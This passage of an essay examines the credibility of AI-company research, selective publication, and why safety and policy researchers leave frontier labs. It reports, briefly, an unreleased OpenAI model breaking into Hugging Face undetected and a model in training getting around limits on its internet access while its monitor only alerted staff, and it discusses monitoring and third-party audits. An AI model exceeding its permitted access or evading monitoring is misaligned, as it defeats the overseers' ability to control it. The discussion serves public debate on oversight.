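The difference in typical citations remains, and it has ordinary explanations. Companies hire well-known researchers and publish widely used tools. Gnewuch and Ruas mention the paper that introduced PyTorch, Meta's software for building AI models. People cite that paper because they used the software. Citing a paper doesn't necessarily mean agreeing with its conclusions, and citation counts leave out papers that a company held back. But if company papers do lean one way, the bias will reach more people because so many read and cite these papers.

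### How honest papers can add up to a false picture

Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published paper is sound. Suppose a product causes some harm, and a company runs ten studies of it, each with an 80% chance of reaching the right answer. On average, eight studies will find the harm and two will miss it. If the company publishes both studies that missed the harm but only two of the eight that found it, readers will see an even split.

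A reader who starts at even odds that the harm is real should multiply those odds by four (0.8 divided by 0.2) for each study that finds it and divide them by four for each study that misses it. If she saw all ten studies, her odds would be 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. If she sees only the four published papers and assumes that nothing is missing, her odds stay even. A journal's reviewers could check all four papers thoroughly and find no mistakes.

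She could judge the evidence much better if she knew the company's publication rule. Under that rule, the company publishes equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable papers if the harm is real, but 16 of every 17 published papers should be favourable if it is not real. Seeing two of each would then make the harm about 95% likely. If she also knew that the company had run ten studies, she could infer that the six unpublished ones all found harm, because the company publishes every favourable study.

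Real readers know neither the company's rule for publishing studies nor how many it ran. In their earlier paper on technology research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a study in which Facebook employees reported that one of the company's measures had substantially reduced hate speech. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no published Facebook research on failed measures, although the company had presumably tried several over the years. Outsiders could not tell whether the reported measure was Facebook's first attempt or just the first that worked.

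### What a missing study can tell readers

Sometimes people do learn that a company ran a study and never published it. Under the invented company's rule, such silence is strong evidence. If the harm is real, the study finds it with a probability of 0.8 and the company then withholds the result with a probability of 0.75, so the chance of silence is 0.60. If there is no harm, the study raises a false alarm with a probability of 0.2, and the chance of silence is 0.15. For a reader who starts at even odds, the probability that the harm is real becomes

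0.5 × 0.60 / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.80.

Reading the unfavourable paper itself would have moved her to the same 80%, since this company withholds nothing else.

Real companies leave studies unpublished for many other reasons. Suppose the invented company also drops half of all its studies, whatever the result, because staff leave or the data turn out to be poor. The chance that a study goes unpublished is then 0.80 if the harm is real and 0.575 if it is not, so the reader should raise the estimated probability of harm only to about 58%. Meta's explanation of Project Mercury, its unpublished study of people who stopped using Facebook, matters because the more often Meta abandons studies over flawed methods, the less its silence about this one suggests harm.

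Readers can infer even less from a company's silence when they don't know whether a study exists, because the lack of a paper may mean that there was no study. If there were a 10% chance that the company had studied the harm, the lack of a paper would raise the probability that the harm is real from 50% to about 51%. Outsiders are roughly in this position with OpenAI's research on job losses, because they have no list of the studies its economists began.

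Medical researchers deal with this by registering trials before they know the results. An AI company could similarly publish the title and start date of each social-impact study when it begins. Outsiders would then at least know which results to ask for, and the company would not have to release private data. A company that wanted to cheat could still run informal analyses first and register only the studies that looked promising.

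### Do readers trust company research less?

The best-known experiment on this also comes from medicine. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues asked 269 specialists in internal medicine to read summaries of trials of three imaginary drugs. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary disclosed no funding source, funding from the US government's National Institutes of Health, or funding from a drug company with financial ties to the lead author. According to a summary by NEJM, the medical journal that published the experiment, the doctors trusted rigorous trials more. They also considered company-funded trials less rigorous, had less confidence in them and were less willing to prescribe the drug.

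The doctors trusted even large, well-designed trials less when a company had paid for them. This worried Kesselheim and his colleagues, who thought that a trial's rigour, "not its funding disclosure", should be a primary reason for believing it (quoted by the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard, 2012). NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) defends the doctors. Cochrane's figures support some discount, because sponsored studies had more favourable results even though their methods looked about as good as those of other studies, a difference that a doctor would miss by judging trials on their methods alone.

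Later experiments suggest the discount is less reliable. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) sent 1,566 Dutch psychiatrists one of four summaries of a trial of an invented antipsychotic, and 395 completed the questionnaire. The average credibility score was 4.64 out of 10 when the summary disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it did not, a difference that could easily be chance. But when asked afterwards, they strongly agreed that drug companies can influence results. A randomised trial with general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, also found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence.

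A difference in design may explain the conflicting results. The doctors in Kesselheim's experiment knew it was about funding disclosure, according to the NEJM post that defended them. The Dutch psychiatrists did not know their experiment's purpose, and each saw only one summary. People may discount company research mainly when reminded to, and in a policy debate the other side will usually remind them.

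A small study suggests that hidden involvement does more damage to credibility. In *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, 50 hospital clinicians read an account of an antidepressant study and found it far less credible when they learned that the researchers had financial conflicts and that a ghostwriter had been involved. The experiment could not separate the effect of the ghostwriter from that of the financial conflicts. It is also unclear how readers of Google's paper on recommendation systems would have reacted to a note saying that a manager had asked for a positive tone.

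### Trust in AI companies

Surveys show that Americans are wary of AI companies, but not that they disbelieve the companies' research. A person could think a company reckless and still believe its figures on unemployment. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February. About six in ten were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The figure was 65% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans, though the parties had hardly differed two years earlier.

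Other polls are less directly relevant. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses in general to use AI responsibly. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that seven of the ten leading AI brands had lost trust over the year, but that trust in ChatGPT and Gemini had risen in nearly every non-English-speaking country it tracked. If trust in a brand affects how people receive its research, readers in Washington might be more suspicious of an OpenAI policy paper than readers in Nairobi.

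Resigning may not remove all of the suspicion. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) found that Americans viewed AI scientists less favourably than scientists in general or climate scientists, largely because they doubted AI scientists' prudence. The survey did not separate company staff from academics. A researcher who leaves OpenAI is still an AI researcher and may face the same doubts. Moving into government might not help either, since 67% of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI.

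The evidence that policymakers discount company research is so far mostly what people like Brundage say they have noticed. A useful experiment would give legislators' staff the same policy memo under the name of OpenAI, a university or a nonprofit, and vary whether it argued for or against a rule OpenAI wanted.

### Hype and regulatory capture

Brundage complained that people dismiss industry claims of rapid progress as hype. This mattered to him because he had come to think that most policymakers won't act unless they believe a problem is urgent. Listeners do have a reason to be careful, since a company that says its technology is improving fast is also giving investors a reason to buy its shares.

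David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a different accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. After Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of increasingly powerful AI, Sacks replied on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Regulatory capture usually means that an industry controls the officials who regulate it, but Sacks seems to have meant that Anthropic was frightening legislators into passing rules that it could afford to follow and smaller companies could not.

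Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded that SB 53, a California AI safety law the company had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. That is a good answer about start-ups, at least for this law, but a weaker one about Anthropic's larger rivals, because a rule that requires what Anthropic already does would cost them more than it cost Anthropic. Still, one would also expect a company that sincerely believed its warnings, including those about jobs, to want its rivals to follow the same rules.

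Sacks had interests too, since he was a technology investor and worked for an administration that wanted to limit state regulation of AI. Anyone who discounts Clark's essay because of Anthropic's interests should discount Sacks's reply for the same reason.

Readers can also suspect industry motives behind calls to delay regulation. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, criticise an article that argued for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt far-reaching AI rules. Five of the article's seventeen authors had company ties that it did not list, including a senior post at Meta and links to several start-ups. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. Since AI companies that ask for regulation risk being accused of regulatory capture, readers can find a selfish motive for either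 position, and that motive doesn't help them choose between the two.

### When the discount is deserved

A company's statements deserve more trust when they go against its interests than when they serve them. Suppose the company in the invented studies no longer hides anything but turns half of its unfavourable results into favourable ones by adjusting the analysis. An unfavourable paper still moves a reader from 50% to 80% confidence that the harm is real, because nobody would have tilted a study in that direction. A favourable paper would once have moved her from 50% to 80% confidence that the product was safe, but now it should move her only to 60%.

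It is unclear whether readers reason this way. The Dutch psychiatrists rated the unfavourable trial 0.81 points more credible on the ten-point scale, but the difference was about the same whether or not a company had paid for the trial. They apparently distrusted good news about a drug in general. In AI it is also hard to say which statements go against a company's interests, since a warning that a model is dangerously capable can work as an advertisement.

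Disclosure helps readers only when authors provide it. Among the social media papers that Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined, 227 explicitly declared no competing interests, and 42% of those had ties that the journals' rules appeared to cover. A third of the academic editors had ties too, and the published papers disclosed none of those ties. In-house researchers at least have the company's name on their work, unless their employer tells them to remove it. But readers cannot tell from the name what company reviewers cut or which other studies they held back.

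Open data helps because sceptics can repeat the analysis, but they still can't see unpublished studies, and companies can't simply post users' private conversations online. Much policy research doesn't need private data, though. If an economist at OpenAI bases a forecast on public employment figures and shares the calculations, readers can check the argument and mostly ignore who wrote it. When an argument depends on something only insiders have seen, readers have to rely on the author, so the affiliation should count for much more.

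Researchers outside companies have ties as well. According to Gnewuch and Ruas, an earlier study found that 59% of papers on the ethical and social implications of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies. Nonprofit researchers, including former company staff, need donors, who have opinions about AI. Strauss and colleagues received money from the Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. They work for a project that promotes disclosure by AI companies, and they concluded that AI companies should disclose more. They may well be right, but readers would question a company researcher whose findings suited an employer that well.

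A foundation usually has less to lose from an unwelcome finding than a company whose product is under study, so its financial conflict is probably smaller. Changing jobs does less to remove ideological bias. Strauss and colleagues trace the preoccupation with extinction to philosophers and university centres as well as companies. If readers think Brundage overestimates the pace of AI because he spent six years among people who believed in it, they have little reason to trust his forecasts more immediately after he resigned.

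## What access and influence do policy researchers give up by leaving?

On their last day, a researcher who resigns from a frontier developer loses access to the company's private information and stops hearing about decisions in time to object. Sceptical readers may trust them more after they leave, but that may take years. Outsiders can replace some of the lost access and influence, so how much a researcher gives up depends on what they study and whom they want to influence.

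### What a researcher loses

Some employees can use a model before its release. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* gives the example of Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model whose hacking abilities led the company to take extra precautions. OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach its highest level of concern for cybersecurity. A policy researcher with access could have checked how much the model helped an amateur attacker and then argued for particular safeguards, while an outsider had to rely on the company's description.

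Companies can restore this access after a researcher leaves. OpenAI offered Brundage early access to its models for his next project, funding, and credits for using its released models, and assured him that it would not review the work before publication. He hesitated because accepting might compromise his independence or appear to. A company can also withdraw access it grants as a favour, which gives the researcher a reason to stay on good terms with it.

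Researchers who leave also lose access to usage data, which is hard to replace. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues searched Claude conversations for harmful exchanges, which nobody outside Anthropic could have done without the company's help. Outsiders can survey users or ask volunteers to donate their chats, but people who agree to share their conversations probably have less to hide than those who refuse. OpenAI now lets some outside economists use its data, though it chooses the projects.

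Insiders also learn about technical trends early. In his resignation post, Brundage wrote that people at frontier developers had realised over several years that a model performs better if it uses more computing power to answer questions, as well as in training. He added that public analysis of what this meant for policy had only recently begun in earnest. The delay matters because a law that covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power could miss one that performs better by working longer on each answer. Outsiders usually learn about such trends later, from products, prices and published papers. Someone who has just left still knows about some trends before they do, but this advantage won't last long because the field moves so fast.

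Researchers who leave lose informal contact with decision-makers, which is easy to underrate. Brundage got comments from Jason Kwon and Sam Altman even on his resignation post before he published it. An outsider can ask for a meeting but will rarely overhear that a launch is three weeks away. Former senior staff can probably still get their calls returned, while a junior analyst who resigns may find that nobody at the company has time for them.

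Researchers who leave also lose their say in release decisions. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 after the model failed the company's own safety tests. Whoever designed those tests and explained the results to executives may have affected the public more than most policy papers do. Outsiders can't take part in such a decision unless the company invites them, but they can try to shift it elsewhere, such as to government. In July 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* joked that the only important question about a new language model had lately been whether the Trump administration would let anyone use it. If officials can hold up a launch, the people who advise them also have some influence over it.

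### The gap between private and public models

When Brundage left, he wrote that there wasn't "a large gap" between the capabilities inside AI companies and those available to the public. He was wondering why people in the industry found it easier to feel that very powerful AI was coming, given that they had little more to go on. As an adviser to OpenAI's leaders, he was well placed to judge that company's models, though he presumably knew less about its rivals'.

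His claim no longer describes OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone knowing, according to the Chinese technology site ifanr's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信* (2026). GPT-6.1 Astra then failed its safety tests. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) adds that OpenAI had stopped training its most advanced models. Outsiders can't measure the gap without testing the unreleased models.

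When a company withholds a model because it is dangerous, some employees can study it while the public keeps using an older one. A sound decision to withhold a model could therefore make outside research harder.

This only partly weakens Brundage's argument, since he planned to argue for urgency from public sources. The public now knows about the Hugging Face attack and the cancelled launch, so an outsider can argue for urgency at least as well as in 2024. The gap matters more for detailed work. Someone drafting a rule on AI hacking tools needs to know what the newest models can do and how well each safeguard works, and press reports are a poor substitute for testing both.

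Working inside can also change what a researcher believes. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, had led the team that explained its models and their risks to the public. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026), describes him as neither a programmer nor a product of Silicon Valley. When Robinson joined in 2023, he doubted both the excitement about AI and the warnings of catastrophe. Three years later, he was no longer sure the warnings were wrong.

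Marshall had been looking for someone like Robinson, with an outsider's background and a close view of the work. But he suspected that Robinson had absorbed some of the company's assumptions, as people tend to after three years in a job. A change of mind like Robinson's could come from better evidence or from spending every day with people who already held the view. It is hard for researchers to learn what insiders know without risking adopting their assumptions.

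### The record on system cards and red teaming

Brundage credited his teams with external red teaming and the first several system cards, which are the best evidence that policy researchers can change a company from inside. When red teamers find a problem before release, staff can retrain the model, add filters or delay the launch. Outsiders can do the testing, but they need someone inside to give them early access and to get engineers to fix what they find.

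OpenAI's documents support part of Brundage's claim. Its 2022 account of the risks of DALL·E 2, an image generator, lists Brundage and Pamela Mishkin among its five authors and describes how the company recruited outside experts to test the system. Nobody seems to have disputed the credit publicly. But the idea of publishing a report with a model was older, since Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues had proposed "model cards" a few years earlier, when Mitchell and Gebru worked at Google. An author list also can't show whether someone else at OpenAI would have introduced the practices if Brundage's teams had not.

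System cards outlasted the team that had promoted them. Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to ifanr, and led the drafting of the current version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for assessing and managing severe risks from its models. Other developers publish similar reports. A think tank could have recommended them without any access, but by publishing several itself, OpenAI probably made it harder for competitors to call the idea impractical.

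Writing the report does not give its author power over the launch, and a researcher in Robinson's job could describe a failure accurately and still be unable to prevent the next one. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI strengthened its security, but a model in training still got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system was meant to shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted staff. Robinson discussed this failure in the essay announcing his resignation, ifanr reports.

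Companies may not deliver the resources they promise, either. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to Superalignment, a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker, puts the team's share at around 1–2%. Superalignment did technical work and needed far more computing power than a policy team would. But if OpenAI could fall so far short of a public pledge, a policy researcher has reason to be wary of a manager's private assurance.

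### Reasons to stay

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, made a well-known case for staying in his January 2025 essay "Ten people on the inside". He imagined a company that is rushing to build powerful AI and whose leaders don't take the risk of losing control of it very seriously. About ten employees do, but they have little authority and few resources, so they can only use safety measures that take little to implement and don't get in their colleagues' way. Shlegeris thought the group could still be useful, and that researchers outside the company could help by working out suitable measures in advance.

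The argument fits engineers better than policy researchers. Ten engineers might be able to install a monitor that catches a model misbehaving, even if their bosses have no interest in it. Ten policy researchers at the same company would need an executive to take their advice or a reviewer to let them publish it, and Shlegeris assumes those people are not very concerned.

His essay raised the question of whether fewer safety staff should quit in protest. One objection was that many people had left because they expected to achieve more elsewhere, so an argument against protest resignations doesn't apply to them. Brundage left for that reason, by his own account. A former OpenAI employee said in the same discussion that he had left partly because he found the company's leadership untrustworthy, and not because of its safety policies. If he was right about the leaders, the case for staying is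 also weaker, because ten conscientious people can accomplish much less if their bosses don't keep their word.

Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in 2025 even though he thought that AI had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He wanted to help design Claude's character, and only Anthropic could give him that job. The publishing terms he had negotiated also left him free to write about most other subjects.

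His reasoning is persuasive for work that exists only inside a company, but less so for someone in Brundage's position, because universities and nonprofits also employ people to study all six subjects he listed.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, recommends judging jobs at AI companies role by role. It has favoured work on safety, security and governance over work that makes AI more capable. That approach is sensible, but two people with the same job title may have very different amounts of influence. A policy researcher deciding whether to stay would learn more by listing the decisions they changed in the past year.

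Employees can also try to influence governments without resigning. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* discusses a letter in which 1,224 staff of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. The letter carries weight because the signatories still work in the industry, and it would have been easier to dismiss as the complaint of a few disappointed people if they had all resigned first.

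But the letter doesn't show that staff can argue freely against their employers. Constantin notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for the industry to slow down and that Sam Altman has backed his plan. The signatories' position was therefore fairly close to what their chief executives had said in public. A better test would be a letter from OpenAI staff supporting a bill that OpenAI was lobbying against.

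### Who would take over?

The influence a researcher gives up by leaving depends on whether someone else would take over the work and how persuasive that person would be. Suppose a researcher persuades managers to fix three serious problems a year. By leaving, she gives up one of those fixes a year if her successor would get two problems fixed, and all three if the company would close the post. If her successor would be more persuasive than she was, her leaving does some good.

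OpenAI's record suggests that a company may close a team when its senior members leave. OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left, and later dissolved the team that was to take over some of its projects. Earlier in 2024, it had disbanded the Superalignment team in the same month that both of the team's leaders left, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. These cases don't show that the resignations caused the closures. A company might lose interest in a subject first, and the people who work on it might leave because they notice.

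The safety reports survived better than the teams did, perhaps because a company that has promised a report with every major model has to find someone to write it. It doesn't have to replace a researcher who was writing about international cooperation over AI. A researcher who plans to leave could therefore do some good by first getting the company to commit publicly to the work, so that a successor continues it.

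Successors may also differ from the people they replace. If those most worried about AI keep leaving, the remaining staff will be less worried on average, and they will help choose the next recruits. Shlegeris's ten people could become three in this way, even if each resignation made sense on its own. But a company whose safety staff keep leaving may decide to treat the rest better. In response to Robinson's resignation, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers (*OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026), though it had other reasons to act after the Hugging Face attack.

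### Yoshua Bengio's appeal

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, argues against staying in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an appeal to researchers he trained and others who built on his work. He concedes that company employees have "vastly more information and resources" than the public and that there are real reasons to stay. But he says safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship.

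Bengio then gives reasons to doubt that company leaders will fix this. Shareholders, profits and competition constrain them, and each believes their own company has to beat the others. He says Altman, Amodei and others have often spoken about the danger but have not done enough about it. He also quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and described colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and just tried to make their own work as safe as they could. An employee can sincerely believe they are one of Shlegeris's ten people when in practice they have accepted the race as Coxon's colleagues did.

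The main disagreement is over how safety work affects the AI race. If it mostly removes obstacles to a launch, careful people speed up the companies they work for, but if it sometimes stops a launch, they can slow those companies down by staying. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that safety work can stop a launch, since the company's own tests revealed the problem. Bengio could answer that one cancelled launch does little to slow a race between several companies, and that OpenAI could try again with another model.

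Bengio is also recruiting. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he writes that the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He says it lacks time and "people like you". His interest in hiring doesn't make him wrong, and LawZero's funding gives some researchers who quit somewhere to go, which answers a practical objection to leaving. But its work is mainly technical, so a specialist in licensing or labour economics could not assume that it would have a job for them.

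Bengio's argument does not depend on publication limits. On his view, a researcher who could publish anything would still be helping a company in the race. But he also doubts that governments will regulate AI sufficiently in time. If he is right about that, leaving a company to write proposals for governments looks less promising than leaving it to build safer AI.

### David Robinson's resignation

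Robinson explained why he left in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and was not taking the care he thought necessary, as Constantin quotes him. OpenAI is proud of what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, then finding and fixing its problems. Robinson argued that this approach guarantees occasional failures, and that they get bigger as models become more capable.

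David Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations and busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had never met a colleague with experience of safety in aviation or nuclear power, or of managing risk in the financial system, according to ifanr. Marshall took Robinson's basic argument to be that government regulation is required. Robinson also thought the problem went deeper than particular rules or new laws, and he told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

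None of these accounts gives limits on publishing as a reason for leaving. His job was to produce documents for the public, and OpenAI released a dozen safety reports he had overseen. Reviewers may have changed some of them, but that was not his complaint. His experience is a warning to researchers who hope the right to publish will keep them satisfied, because a company can publish a detailed account of a model's risks and launch the model the same day.

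Leaving gave him a public platform, but he met some of the suspicion that Brundage had hoped to escape. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, most of the comments ifanr describes were hostile, and some people suggested that he had found his conscience after his stock options vested. On X, one user wanted everyone who leaves an AI company on moral grounds to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. The request is reasonable, since a former employee with shares still has a financial interest in the company. Disclosure would also protect honest leavers, because their criticism should be more believable if it could lower the value of their own shares.

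### Influence beyond one company

Leaving can reduce a researcher's influence on their employer while increasing their influence on everybody else. A researcher who wants OpenAI to test its next model differently will usually do better inside the company, if managers listen. But to get the same testing requirement applied to all developers, they have to persuade legislators, who may trust them more if OpenAI does not pay them. Brundage made roughly this calculation; he was sad to lose some opportunities at OpenAI but hoped to make up for them by having more influence on the wider field.

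Resignations can get politicians' attention quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that after Coxon left Anthropic, Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Two current Anthropic employees also agreed with Coxon publicly, so his departure had at least a small effect on what people still inside would say. But Sanders had called for AI safeguards before. Coxon gave him a useful witness, which is easier than changing a politician's mind and much easier than getting a bill through Congress.

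Resignations may also become less newsworthy as they become more common. Commenters on Robinson's essay complained that they saw a post like it every two weeks. A policy researcher gets attention for resigning once, at most, and then has to rely on the quality of their work. Government officials drafting a rule need someone who will answer technical questions for months, including dull ones about definitions and thresholds.

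Leaving sometimes makes it easier to discuss a commercial decision that insiders oppose. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI in early 2026, warned publicly about its plans for advertising. OpenAI had promised to label adverts and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig feared that the company was building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules", according to Tech Brew (2026). She gave up the chance to argue about those rules at internal meetings, but could warn users and regulators about a problem that might also arise at other companies.

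Researchers who leave can also move to government. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and later became chief scientist of the UK's AI safety institute, a state body that tests advanced models, sometimes before release. Someone in such a job can see more than most outsiders and advise officials directly, but their new employer has its own views on what staff should publish, and they depend on companies to provide the models.

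Outsiders have another advantage when they study the whole industry. An OpenAI employee can't easily criticise Google's safety reports without seeming to attack a competitor, and Google is unlikely to show that employee its internal tests. A researcher who leaves to work independently can apply the same standard to both companies and ask both for evidence. They may get less information from OpenAI than they did as an employee, but a legislator writing a rule for every developer needs information about more than one company.

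## What did the researchers who left OpenAI publish afterwards?

If publication review was holding back good work, people who left should have published things they could not have published as employees. Miles Brundage, Tom Cunningham, Steven Adler and Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, allow only a rough test of this, because nobody knows what they would have written if they had stayed. All four were also prominent enough for outsiders to follow, and a researcher who resigned and published nothing would be easy to miss.

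### Brundage's essays

Brundage left OpenAI at the end of October 2024. His newsletter, where he posts most of his shorter work, lists twelve pieces between 15 January and 19 June 2025, about one every two weeks. He had expected leaving to change how quickly he shared his findings, and it clearly did. When Vice President JD Vance spoke at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February, Brundage published his reaction the same day, from the airport. An OpenAI employee would probably have struggled to get the lawyers and the communications team to approve comments on the vice president that quickly.

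There is also some evidence that he wrote more candidly after leaving. In January 2025 he commented on a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and concluded that big companies could mostly comply with even its most intensive requirements. OpenAI was one of the companies the code was meant for. If an OpenAI employee had written this, officials could have quoted it whenever the company asked for weaker rules.

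The essays covered less than he had planned. Going by their titles and summaries, they match the six interests in his resignation post as follows.

| Interest listed in October 2024 | Essays from January to June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Assessing and forecasting AI progress | *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1* |
| Regulation of frontier safety and security | Comments on the EU code; *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*; *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy*; *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* |
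| Economic effects | None |
| Beneficial applications | None |
| Compute governance | None as the main subject |
| AI "grand strategy" | *America First Meets Safety First*; an essay on Iran and international inspection of AI |

Brundage had given a lack of time for important topics as a reason for leaving OpenAI, but he still had to drop most of them after he left. In February 2025 he published a list of five very important topics that he would not be working on that year. This was consistent with his earlier statement that he would probably go deep on one or two topics after a few months of exploring.

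The "levels of AI" paper, which he had hoped to publish with OpenAI, is not among the twelve pieces either. His team had written it as employees, so he may have had no right to release it alone after he left, even though he was free to start new work.

### The dispute over GPT-2

In March 2025 Brundage publicly contradicted OpenAI's account of its own past. In a new post on safety, the company had said it was too cautious about GPT-2 because it then expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, which made it sensible to treat even weak systems as dangerous.

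Brundage had taken part in the discussions about the release, and he rejected this explanation on X. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Brundage asked which part of the decision had assumed a sudden jump and answered, "None of it". OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He thought this was exactly what the company now calls iterative deployment. Many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time.

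He cared about the history because of its implications for later models. If the caution over GPT-2 was a mistake, anyone who wants to delay a release seems to need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and otherwise the company should "just keep shipping". He praised most of the post but called that mentality very dangerous for advanced AI.

This is one of the better examples of something he could hardly have published while at OpenAI. He said that if he were still there he would be asking why the company's post was written that way, which suggests that as an employee he would have raised it with colleagues without the public hearing about it. But his criticism was a series of social media posts, not research, and other people criticised the same OpenAI post without having to resign. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, said it felt like marketing.

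Brundage, unlike Marcus, could say what OpenAI's staff had been thinking in 2019, but he was also defending his own record. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune, so readers have Brundage's and the company's accounts of the motives, but no documents from 2019 to decide between them.

### The founding of AVERI

Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025 and launched it publicly in January 2026, almost fifteen months after he left OpenAI. The nonprofit think tank advocates outside audits of every frontier developer's safety and security. *The Launch of AVERI* names six colleagues. Brundage told Fortune that the institute did not intend to become an auditor itself, though it runs pilot projects to show that audits can work.

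Its founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), has 48 authors, including Steven Adler and Yoshua Bengio. They define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous third-party check of a company's safety and security claims and of how its practices compare with relevant standards. The definition requires auditors to have deep and secure access to non-public information. The authors argue that public information rarely lets outsiders tell "whether negative findings were softened or withheld". When companies do give outsiders more access, they can strongly influence what those outsiders examine, when they do it and what they publish.

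Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first roughly matches the best current work by outside testers, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach the second soon, where auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and look at the whole organisation. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, and governments could rely on the result in a treaty.

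The paper is mainly about safety and security, but its list of risks for auditors to examine includes addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm. An auditor with the access the paper recommends could check whether a reassuring study of chatbot addiction was typical of the company's findings.

Brundage could have published the basic idea of this paper while at OpenAI. In his launch post he pointed readers to an earlier paper that had proposed third-party auditing, apparently *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which he and many co-authors published in 2020, when he worked there. The later paper is much more detailed and gives more pointed advice, including a government-approved body to oversee the auditors and waiting periods for people who move between industry and auditing. OpenAI might have allowed all that too, but it is harder to imagine the company letting an employee spend most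 of his time building an institute to investigate OpenAI and its competitors.

### An audit with no published score

AVERI's best-known pilot, which tested a Google model in August 2026, addressed a problem for outside testers. If they send their questions to a company's model in the ordinary way, the company can see the questions and could train later models to do well on them. The alternative is for the company to give testers the model itself, which it will almost never do.

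MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI and Google put encrypted questions and an encrypted model into a secure enclave, an area of a computer that even the computer's owner should not be able to look into. They first had to agree on the code that would run there. Google never saw the questions, AVERI never saw the model's inner workings, and only AVERI could read and grade the answers. The protection was imperfect because AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code and had to rely on Google's own services to confirm that the enclave was secure.

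Google DeepMind (2026) called it the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, "frontier class" model. "Frontier class" is a generous label for the model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had marketed as the cheapest and fastest in its family.

AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The reason may be harmless, since the aim was to test the method and the sample was small. But AVERI's head left OpenAI partly for more freedom to publish, and his institute now holds an unpublished finding about a Google product. The public can't tell whether Google would have agreed to release a score, good or bad.

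### Cunningham, Adler and Campbell

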